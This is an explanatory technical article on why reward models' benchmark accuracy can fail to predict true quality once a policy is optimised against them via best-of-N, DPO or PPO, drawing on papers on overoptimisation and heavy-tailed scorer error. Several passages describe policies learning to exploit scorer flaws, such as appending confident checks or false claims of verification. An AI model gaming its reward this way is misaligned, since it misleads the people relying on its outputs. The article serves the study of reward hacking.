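# Why benchmark accuracy of reward models can fail on the outputs of a policy optimised against them

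## What does benchmark accuracy measure, and what is the scorer then used for?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models need this score because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, and people cannot judge every response that training produces. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human or AI judgements, train the reward model to reproduce them, and then improve a language model by training it to produce responses with high scores.

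Before that last step they usually check the reward model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of prompts and responses for which the better response is already known. The reward model's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes this accuracy as the primary metric for reward models. But the language model's responses then shift towards whatever the reward model scores highly, while the benchmark's responses stay the same, so a good benchmark result may not carry over to the new responses.

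### The policy and the scorer

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Sampling from the policy means drawing a response at random according to these probabilities, and training the policy means changing them. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the policy before optimisation starts, usually a model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

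A scorer is any system whose score somebody optimises. Reward models are the classic example. To make the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) removed the final layer of a fine-tuned language model and trained the rest to output a single number. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to rate or compare responses. A learned verifier is a model trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

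All of these stand in for the true reward $r_G$, the quality that developers care about. Developers can sometimes check it directly, as when a maths problem has a known answer, but the check tends to be imperfect. Shang and colleagues point out that automatic rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete.

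### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and thirty-six preference pairs. Each pair consists of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

To turn pairs into scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

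$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal scores, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either. If one response scores 1 higher, the labeller prefers it with probability 73%, and if it scores 3 higher, with probability 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

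This formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. So you can't tell which answer is better from a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another. The formula also constrains scores only through the training pairs, so the network extrapolates when it scores a response unlike any in those pairs.

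### Accuracy is always accuracy over some distribution

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the definition of pairwise accuracy that makes the issue easiest to see. For a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of responses,

$$\text{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\} \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\text{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \text{sign}(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

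Accuracy on a prompt is the fraction of response pairs, over many draws from $\mathcal{D}$, that the scorer and the true reward put in the same order. Accuracy on a set of prompts is the mean of the per-prompt accuracies. It depends on the sign of the gap between two scores, not its size.

Accuracy depends on the mix of pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a scorer correctly orders 98% of easy pairs, where one response is sensible and the other is a mess, and 55% of hard pairs, where both look competent but one contains a mistake. Its accuracy is 93.7% on a test set with nine easy pairs for every hard one, and 59.3% on a test set with nine hard pairs for every easy one. Both figures are correct, but the claim "this reward model is 94% accurate" omits the mix of pairs used to measure it.

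A scorer also can't match human labels much better than the labellers match each other, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. This is one reason later benchmarks moved away from raw human preference towards pairs where somebody could verify that one response was better.

### How a static benchmark fixes the distribution

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and accuracy is the percentage of items on which it scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing yields 50%.

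The sources of the 2,985 trios in the four main sections show what kind of $\mathcal{D}$ this is. Some of the easy chat items pair a response from GPT-4 Turbo with one from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. The code items pair a correct program with a buggy one, in six programming languages. Safety items mostly pair a refusal with harmful text, but some prompts only sound dangerous, and refusing those is a mistake. A harder chat section includes rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt. (A fifth section, with half the weight of the others, reuses older preference test sets.) In many of these pairs, the two responses come from visibly different sources, so a scorer could get some of them right by recognising the stronger model's style.

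The successor, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased queries that people had typed to chatbots, and the responses come from 20 different models, apart from some that humans wrote. The wide pool is deliberate, since reward models lean slightly towards the outputs of the language model they grew out of. How the team decided which response was correct varies by domain:

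- For factuality, GPT-4o labelled responses as accurate or inaccurate, and a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to pick the same response as the most accurate of the four. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed.
- For instructions such as "answer without the letter u", a small program checks compliance.
- For mathematics, the team took the majority answer among many samples as the reference and then checked every item by hand.
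- For the domain called Focus, the wrong responses answer an altered version of the prompt.

The Safety domain relies on written rubrics and manual checks. The sixth domain, Ties, covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

Except in Ties, which has its own scoring rule, each item has one correct response $y^+$ and three incorrect ones. The scorer gets the item right only if it rates the correct response above all three others, $r(x,y^+) > \max_k r(x,y^-_k)$, so guessing yields 25%. LLM judges can also be tested, either by picking the best of the four or by rating each from 1 to 10, with partial credit when ratings tie.

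Scores in the two formats are not directly comparable. If a scorer wins 90% of the pairs inside these four-way items, its four-way accuracy can be anywhere from 70%, if every error falls on a different item, to 90%, if the errors fall three to an item. The final score is also an unweighted average over domains, so the 102 prompts in Ties count as much as the 495 in Focus. This weighting is another choice about $\mathcal{D}$, and it need not match actual use.

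### Three uses of a scorer

The simplest use of the scorer is best-of-N, which samples $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ from the policy, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. This happens at inference and doesn't change the language model's weights. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that the method is also called rejection sampling or reranking.

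A scorer can also label training data for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In the version that Rafailov and colleagues describe, humans mark the better of two responses sampled from the reference policy for each prompt, and the policy is trained on this fixed set of pairs so that chosen responses gain probability relative to rejected ones. A scorer can replace the human labellers at lower cost. For example, Malik and colleagues describe a preference set of 270,000 pairs for the open Tulu 3 models in which GPT-4o acted as the judge. DPO uses no separate reward model during training. Instead, the policy itself defines an implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\beta$ is a constant, and *RewardBench* uses this quantity to test DPO-trained models as scorers.

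Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses the reward model inside the training loop. In the setup of Ouyang and colleagues, the policy responds to a random prompt, and the reward model gives the response a single score. PPO then updates the policy's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy. The prompts need no human labels at this stage, because the reward model alone scores the responses.

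One item in *RewardBench 2* gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The correct response calls it acute and scalene. The three incorrect ones call it obtuse, and two of them justify this by claiming that 80° is greater than 90°. A team might pick a scorer because it does well on such items, then use it to score its own model's responses, which can differ from those in the benchmark.

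| Situation | Responses the scorer has to rank | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | One "acute scalene", three "obtuse" | The benchmark's pool of models, fixed in advance |
| Best-of-N with $N = 64$ | 64 answers, most of them "acute scalene", a few "acute isosceles" | The team's own model, unchanged |
| Labelling for DPO | Two answers, scored once before training | The reference policy, or other models if the team reuses public data |
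| PPO | New answers after every update | The current policy, which earlier scores have already shaped |

No benchmark response to this prompt made the "isosceles" mistake, so the scorer could get this item right and still miss that mistake. PPO can move the policy's outputs even further from the benchmark responses. If the scorer happens to favour answers that end with a confident "check", the policy will learn to append one. After enough updates, the scorer will be comparing correct and incorrect answers that both end with a check, a comparison that the original four responses don't include.

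### On-policy data and the distance from the reference policy

On-policy outputs are responses sampled from the policy currently being optimised, and all other responses are off-policy. In PPO, the reward model always scores on-policy outputs. DPO pairs are on-policy at best for the first step, when the policy still equals the reference policy, and become off-policy as training changes the policy. Benchmark responses are off-policy for practically every user. Even if a team's starting model is among those that generated the benchmark responses, the model that training produces is not. Best-of-N samples its candidates from an unchanged model, but the responses it returns follow a different distribution, so the model and the selection step together can be treated as an optimised policy.

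The standard measure of how far an optimised policy has moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gave a response one time in a hundred and the optimised policy gives it every time, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6 nats. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction, so two policies can both be 4.6 nats from the same reference policy and have no typical responses in common.

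Training with PPO usually subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the score, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it stops the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model met in training. Rafailov and colleagues likewise write of staying near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. Practitioners, then, have long assumed that a scorer's accuracy is local. One can also extend the region by collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy and retraining the reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, though most of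 their comparisons came from policies that had not yet gone through PPO.

Razin and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning applies the scorer only to the training prompts and the policy's own outputs, so accuracy measured on other prompts and responses may be misleading. Pan, Liang and Lin's survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes this as a problem of extrapolation, because the policy's responses move further and further from the reward model's training data as the policy changes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap".

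Let $\mathcal{D}_{\text{bench}}$ be the benchmark's distribution of prompts and response pairs, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{opt}}$ the distribution that arises when somebody optimises the score. A scorer's accuracy is not necessarily much lower on $\mathcal{D}_{\text{opt}}$. That depends on how it gets benchmark items right, and scorers that do so in different ways can have the same benchmark accuracy. If a scorer can tell a valid derivation from a broken one, that ability plausibly carries over to a new policy's derivations. But if it relies on a feature that merely accompanied quality in the benchmark's responses, such as a polished style, optimisation can produce the feature without the quality.

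## How does choosing the best of many candidates change what the scorer must judge?

Best-of-N is the easiest of the three uses to analyse, because the candidates always come from the unchanged reference policy. Suppose a scorer rates 64 answers and the system returns the top one. If the scorer swaps the 40th and 50th answers, the result is the same, but if it ranks a wrong answer first, the system returns that answer. Pairwise accuracy gives both mistakes the same weight.

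### The quantile of the winner

For a given prompt, we can replace each response's score with its quantile $u$, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. A response at $u = 0.99$ outscores 99% of the policy's responses. If scores never tie, the quantile of a response sampled from this policy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The calibration curve $Q(u)$ is the average true reward of the responses at quantile $u$ of the scorer's ranking. When answers are either right or wrong, $Q(0.99)$ is the share of right answers among responses at the 99th percentile. A scorer that ranks at random has a flat curve. For a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, a perfect scorer's curve is 0 below the median and 1 above it.

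The effect of best-of-N then follows in three steps:

1. The winner's quantile is below $u$ only if all $N$ samples are below $u$, which has probability $u^N$.
2. The derivative of $u^N$ is the winner's probability density, $N u^{N-1}$.
3. A winner at quantile $u$ has expected true reward $Q(u)$, whatever the losing responses were like.

Averaging over all the places where the winner could fall gives the expected true reward of best-of-N:

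$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this identity, which it credits to earlier work. The identity depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes nothing. It also holds for an average over many prompts if $Q$ is averaged the same way.

When the scorer picks the best of $N$ candidates, the winner's score quantile $u$ has density $N u^{N-1}$, which is flat at $N = 1$ and concentrates near $u = 1$ as $N$ grows. The share of winners that come from the top-scoring 1% of the policy's responses is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is 2% at $N = 2$ and 47% at $N = 64$.

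Pairwise accuracy corresponds to one particular value of $N$, namely two. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability $\mu$, and draw two responses. Both are correct with probability $\mu^2$. Exactly one is correct with probability $2\mu(1-\mu)$, and then the scorer picks it with a probability equal to its accuracy on correct-incorrect pairs. So

$$V(2) = \mu^2 + 2\mu(1-\mu) \times \text{accuracy}$$

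The scorer's accuracy on the policy's own responses to a prompt predicts exactly how well best-of-two will do. It is a much weaker guide to best-of-64, which gives the highest-scoring 1% of responses more than twenty times as much weight as best-of-two does.

### Two scorers with nearly the same accuracy

Here is a constructed example. Half of a policy's answers are correct. The sound scorer has $Q = 0.1$ everywhere below the median and $Q = 0.9$ everywhere above it. The defective scorer has the same curve except that $Q = 0$ in the top 1%. One can imagine that one response in a hundred contains a false claim to have verified the result, and that the scorer puts all of these on top. (Strictly, the defect lowers the average from 0.50 to 0.49, so the two curves belong to pools of very slightly different quality.)

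The sound scorer places 90% of correct responses above the median and 90% of incorrect ones below it. In a pair of one correct and one incorrect response, both are therefore on the proper sides with probability 0.81. With probability 0.18, both are on the same side, and the scorer ranks the correct one higher half the time. Its accuracy on pairs is therefore 0.81 + 0.09, or 90.0%. The same calculation gives 88.2% for the defective scorer.

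| $N$ | Winners from the top 1% | $V$, sound scorer | $V$, defective scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

With the defective scorer, true reward peaks at 0.83 when $N = 6$. From $N = 61$ on, the user would be better off with a random response. By $N = 256$, almost every winner comes from the bad 1%.

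The 1.8-point accuracy gap between the scorers does not indicate this either, because a harmless defect can lower accuracy by the same amount. A third scorer with $Q = 0.118$ below the median and $Q = 0.882$ above it also has an accuracy of 88.2%, but its $V$ rises to 0.88 and stays there.

### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Best-of-N makes a response at quantile $u$ about $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the returned responses gives a KL divergence of $\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. For the winner of $N$ draws the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$. That gives the formula in common use:

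$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to 0.64 nats at $N = 4$, 3.17 at $N = 64$ and 4.55 at $N = 256$. The divergence grows slowly because each doubling of $N$ adds at most $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as an equality, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the scorer prefers one. Best-of-N can at most make the preferred output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

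The derivation above assumes that every sample has its own place in the ranking, which is false when samples repeat. If no single response has probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so it is a good approximation when $N^2\delta$ is far below 1. The formula is usually accurate for long worked solutions, which rarely repeat word for word, but it can be badly off for one-word or multiple-choice answers.

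Tied scores have a similar effect. Suppose an LLM judge rates answers from 1 to 10 and gives 5% of them a 10. Once $N$ is a few hundred, at least one candidate almost surely has a 10, and the selection is just a random choice among the candidates that do. The divergence then stops growing at $\log 20$, about 3 nats, and the true reward settles at the average quality of answers scored 10.

The formula depends only on $N$, not on the scorer. In the constructed example, both scorers move the policy by up to 4.55 nats at $N = 256$, but one ends with a true reward of 0.90 and the other with 0.07. In this setting, limiting the divergence just limits $N$, so it protects against a bad region at the top of the ranking only by keeping $N$ too small for the search to find that region.

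### When the true reward must fall

To see when a wider search does harm, consider one extra sample. It changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner, and then the outcome improves or worsens by the change in $Q$ between the two quantiles. The chance that the winner moves from below a given quantile $u$ to above it is $u^N(1-u)$. Adding up the changes gives

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

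The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is largest at $u = N/(N+1)$, which is the 80th percentile for $N = 4$ and about the 98th for $N = 64$. If $Q$ never decreases, no term in the sum is negative, so drawing more candidates never hurts on average. Gui and colleagues also prove that $V$ cannot have more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ rises to a single peak and then falls, $V$ does too, so one can stop at the first $N$ where another sample no longer helps. As $N$ grows without limit, $V$ approaches the value of $Q$ at the top of the ranking.

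So the true reward falls only if the calibration curve turns down somewhere, and for large $N$ the upper end of the curve matters most. Whether the curve turns down there depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

### Gaussian error

In the usual model, the score is the true reward plus an independent error, $S = R + \varepsilon$. A high score can then come from a good response or a large positive error, so picking the candidate with the highest score selects for both.

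Suppose that $R$ and $\varepsilon$ both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between score and true reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this model to connect accuracy with what optimisation achieves. They left accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but a classical result on pairs of normal variables gives it in closed form. Take two responses. The gap between their true rewards and the gap between their scores are also normal with correlation $\rho$, and two such variables have the same sign with probability

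$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The true reward to expect from a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = \rho^2 s$$

so $\rho^2$ is the share of the apparent gain that is real. An accuracy of 75% means $\rho = 0.71$ and a real share of one half. The best of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so with this scorer the selected response would be better than average by the equivalent of only 1.25. An accuracy of 90% gives a real share of 90%, but 60% gives just 10%.

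Under this model, a wider search always raises the true reward, because the real share is the same at every score. Accuracy on the policy's own responses predicts the size of the gain. If scorers behaved this way, pairwise accuracy would be nearly all one needs. But some of the reward models that Wen and colleagues trained did not follow the predicted curve, which they attribute to kinds of error other than independent noise.

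### Errors with longer tails

The Gaussian result depends on how rare large errors are. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if correct and 0 if not, half the answers are correct, and one of them gets a score of 10. If the answer is correct, the error was 9. If it is incorrect, the error was 10. So the odds that it is correct depend on how much likelier an error of 9 is than an error of 10. In general they are

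$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s)}{\Pr(\text{incorrect} \mid s)} = \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} \cdot \frac{p_\varepsilon(s-1)}{p_\varepsilon(s)}$$

where $p_\varepsilon$ is the density of the error. The table works this out for three error distributions with scale parameter 1. It shows the probability that an answer with the given score is correct.

| Error distribution | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 100 | $V(N)$ as $N$ grows |
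|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | Rises towards the best possible value |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | Rises to a plateau |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% | Rises, then returns to the average |

If the scorer's errors are Gaussian, their density drops so fast that a correct answer soon becomes the only plausible explanation for an extreme score. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, their density falls by the same factor with each unit, so beyond a score of 1, a higher score gives no further information about whether the answer is correct. If they follow a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution, their density falls so slowly that an error of 100 is barely less likely than an error of 99, and an extreme score is evidence of a large error and almost nothing else.

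Gui and colleagues prove the same three outcomes for any bounded true reward with an independent error. In the heavy-tailed case, if some $N$ does better than random selection, some finite $N$ is best. When half the answers are correct, they calculate that the best $N$ is 5 for Student-t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Increasing the scale of the error mostly lowers the peak true reward and hardly changes the best $N$.

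With Gaussian error, the highest score among $N$ candidates grows only as the square root of $\log N$, so each further improvement takes many more samples than the one before.

A better scorer delays the decline in true reward under heavy-tailed error but doesn't prevent it. When Gui and colleagues raised the correlation between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 in simulations with Student-t error of 2.5 degrees of freedom, the peak in true reward moved from $N = 12$ to $N = 32$. The loss between the peak and $N = 512$ shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true reward, which is still large for such a high correlation.

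The basic heavy-tail result appeared earlier, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which considers accepting only responses that score above a threshold and then raising the threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the accepted responses returns to that of unselected responses. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average grows without bound. Laplace error satisfies neither condition, so the later analysis adds the plateau. The later analysis also puts the decline at a particular $N$, whereas the threshold argument describes only the limit.

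Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of actual reward models. In one test, they scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were approximately normal. This is only somewhat reassuring because they could observe the scores but not the errors, although they think a light-tailed score with heavy-tailed errors would be unusual. They also say the independence assumption behind the good outcome is probably false in practice.

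### Errors that are largest on bad responses

Even Gaussian error can be harmful if it depends on whether the answer is correct. Suppose correct answers have scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect answers have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A correct answer needs an error of nine standard deviations to score 10, while an incorrect one needs only five. Nearly all answers with very high scores will therefore be incorrect.

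Gui and colleagues prove a general version. If the error is Gaussian and its standard deviation $\sigma$ depends on the true reward, with a peak at one level, then the winner's true reward approaches that level as $N$ grows. This happens because the exponent of the normal density contains $s^2/\sigma^2$, where $s$ is the score, while the true reward enters only in a term proportional to $s$. At high enough scores, the difference in noise outweighs any difference in quality. If the worst responses are the noisiest, best-of-N ends up choosing them, which is worse than choosing at random. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of the true reward never lowers the winner's true reward that far in the limit.

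They simulated this with the scorer's error about seven times as large on the worst responses as on the best. In one run, where the scorer had a rank accuracy of 0.828, the true reward peaked at $N = 32$ and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations at $N = 512$. In the run with the lowest correlation, the true reward peaked at $N = 4$ and ended below the level of random selection. When they reversed the pattern, so that the best responses had the noisiest scores, the true reward was highest at the largest $N$ they tried in all six runs. Whether noise hurts best-of-N therefore depends on which responses have the noisiest scores.

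Bad responses may plausibly have more scoring error, because an answer can go wrong in many ways and the scorer's training data may have included only some of them.

### The same problem as a race between two maxima

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reached similar conclusions from a different starting point. For questions with right and wrong answers, best-of-N succeeds exactly when the top score among correct answers is higher than the top score among incorrect ones. Both top scores rise as $N$ grows, and the one that rises faster is eventually higher.

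This separates the start of the curve from its end. Going from one sample to two helps if and only if accuracy on correct-incorrect pairs is above 50%, as the formula for $V(2)$ also implies. What happens at large $N$ depends on which group's scores dominate in the upper tail. Leaving aside borderline cases, there are four combinations:

| Pairwise accuracy | Group that dominates the upper tail | Typical effect of raising $N$ |
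|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Correct | Steady improvement |
| Below 50% | Correct | Decline at first, then improvement |
| Above 50% | Incorrect | Improvement at first, then decline |
| Below 50% | Incorrect | Steady decline |

A low accuracy can therefore mislead too, since a scorer that loses most pairwise comparisons may still pick well from a thousand candidates.

If both groups have Gaussian scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, a rise followed by a decline occurs when the correct answers have the higher mean and the incorrect ones the larger spread. Yano and colleagues estimate that the incorrect maximum catches up at about

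$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

The exponential makes $n^\star$ very sensitive to the spread of the incorrect answers' scores. Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a mean of 0. If the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, pairwise accuracy is 87% and $n^\star$ is about 3,000. If their standard deviation is 2, accuracy falls to 81% and $n^\star$ falls to 7. The formula is crude at such small numbers because it treats the maximum of $n$ normal draws as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. For 100 draws this gives 3.0, while the real average is 2.5, so the actual crossover comes later. Even with this correction, a small change in accuracy accompanies a huge change in the crossover.

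For right-or-wrong answers, the two accounts are largely the same theory, because both depend on the ratio between the densities of correct and incorrect answers' scores at high scores. The race between maxima is easier to picture and handles groups with different spreads without additions. The calibration curve also covers graded rewards and is exact at every $N$, whereas Yano and colleagues rely on approximations for large $N$.

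They differ on how common the borderline case is. Yano and colleagues call the case "critical" when neither group's maximum score pulls away from the other's, and they expect it to be very rare, because Gaussian scores would need identical distributions in both groups. That expectation is specific to Gaussian scores. If the two groups have the same Laplace or Student-t error and differ only in their means, neither maximum pulls away, and their framework reproduces the plateau and the return to the average.

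In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) give a third account, based on the scores alone rather than on which answers are correct. They derive an upper bound on how much true reward a selection rule can lose, and conclude that light-tailed scores favour best-of-N while heavy-tailed scores call for a more cautious rule. Their use of "heavy-tailed" differs from that in the result on heavy-tailed errors. Hsu and colleagues rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call the tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. For Gui and colleagues and for Kwa and colleagues, a heavy tail means that a few scores lie far above the rest. A pool with one score far above the others could therefore be heavy-tailed by this second definition but light-tailed by that of Hsu and colleagues.

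Using scores alone requires no labelled answers, but it cannot distinguish a long upper tail of excellent answers from one of terrible answers.

### Why a pool of K candidates does not settle larger budgets

To measure $V(N)$, researchers sample a pool of $K$ responses per prompt, score them and check which are correct. For every $N$ up to $K$, they can then average the best-of-N result over all the ways to draw $N$ responses from the pool. At $N = K$ the only possible draw is the whole pool, so best-of-N returns its highest-scoring response. Adding prompts makes these estimates more precise, but it doesn't show how best-of-N would perform for $N$ greater than $K$.

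Adding one candidate to a measured pool of $K$ changes little, since the new candidate wins with probability only $1/(K+1)$. But if a team goes from $K$ candidates to $10K$, the measured pool hardly matters, because nine winners in ten will come from responses the team never examined.

Gui and colleagues show that if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking, and true reward lies between 0 and 1, their values of $V(N)$ differ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^N$. A defect in the top 0.01% can therefore change $V(N)$ by at most 2.5 percentage points with 256 candidates, which is easy to miss, but by up to 63 points with 10,000. They also prove that for any pool size and any margin of error, some calibration curve matches the measured results within that margin but still returns $V$ to the average as $N$ grows.

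In their simulations, Student-t error with 30 degrees of freedom is close to Gaussian except in the far tail. With this error, the true reward was still rising at $N = 512$, the largest budget tested, but the theory guarantees that it eventually returns to the average. A small test would also miss the defect in the constructed example's scorer. A team that tried one to four candidates per prompt would see the true reward rise from 0.49 to 0.68, 0.77 and 0.81, with no sign that it would fall to 0.07 at 256 candidates.

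## Does true quality fall in practice as the search gets wider?

In theory a wider search can lower true quality, but how often it does depends on the errors that actual reward models make. To measure this, researchers need many responses to each prompt and a true reward for each response. Human judgement is too expensive at that scale, so they have either used a larger reward model in place of human judges or chosen tasks where a program can check the answer.

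### A larger reward model as the judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the score of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

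With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score over the starting policy followed one formula for best-of-N and another for PPO:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method and each scorer has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The PPO curve returns to zero at $e$ times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence there, so its decline is more drawn out.

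These formulas were fitted to data rather than derived. However, the team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing searches only up to $N = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the gold score up to $N = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

Larger scorers had a smaller $\beta$. In the PPO runs $\alpha$ hardly changed with the scorer's size, so the benefit of a larger scorer was almost entirely a later and milder decline. More training data also helped, though scorers of every size stayed close to chance below about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but true quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

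Static tests have some support from Gao and colleagues, who found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust under best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size and amount of training data. But those comparisons used responses from the policy itself, so they matched the outputs being scored much more closely than a public benchmark would.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to reach its peak true quality and to fall from it, so a safe number of nats for one method may not be safe for the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the PPO formula also fits the win rates of policies trained with DPO and related methods.

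Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models to test the effect of the amount of preference data. Their gold scorer had 70 billion parameters, and their trained scorers had 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any $N$. As the number of training comparisons $M$ went from 600 to 300,000, this peak rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest trained scorer, a line in $\log M$ fitted practically as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ clearly fitted worse.

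They also prove a ceiling, in a simplified model where true rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

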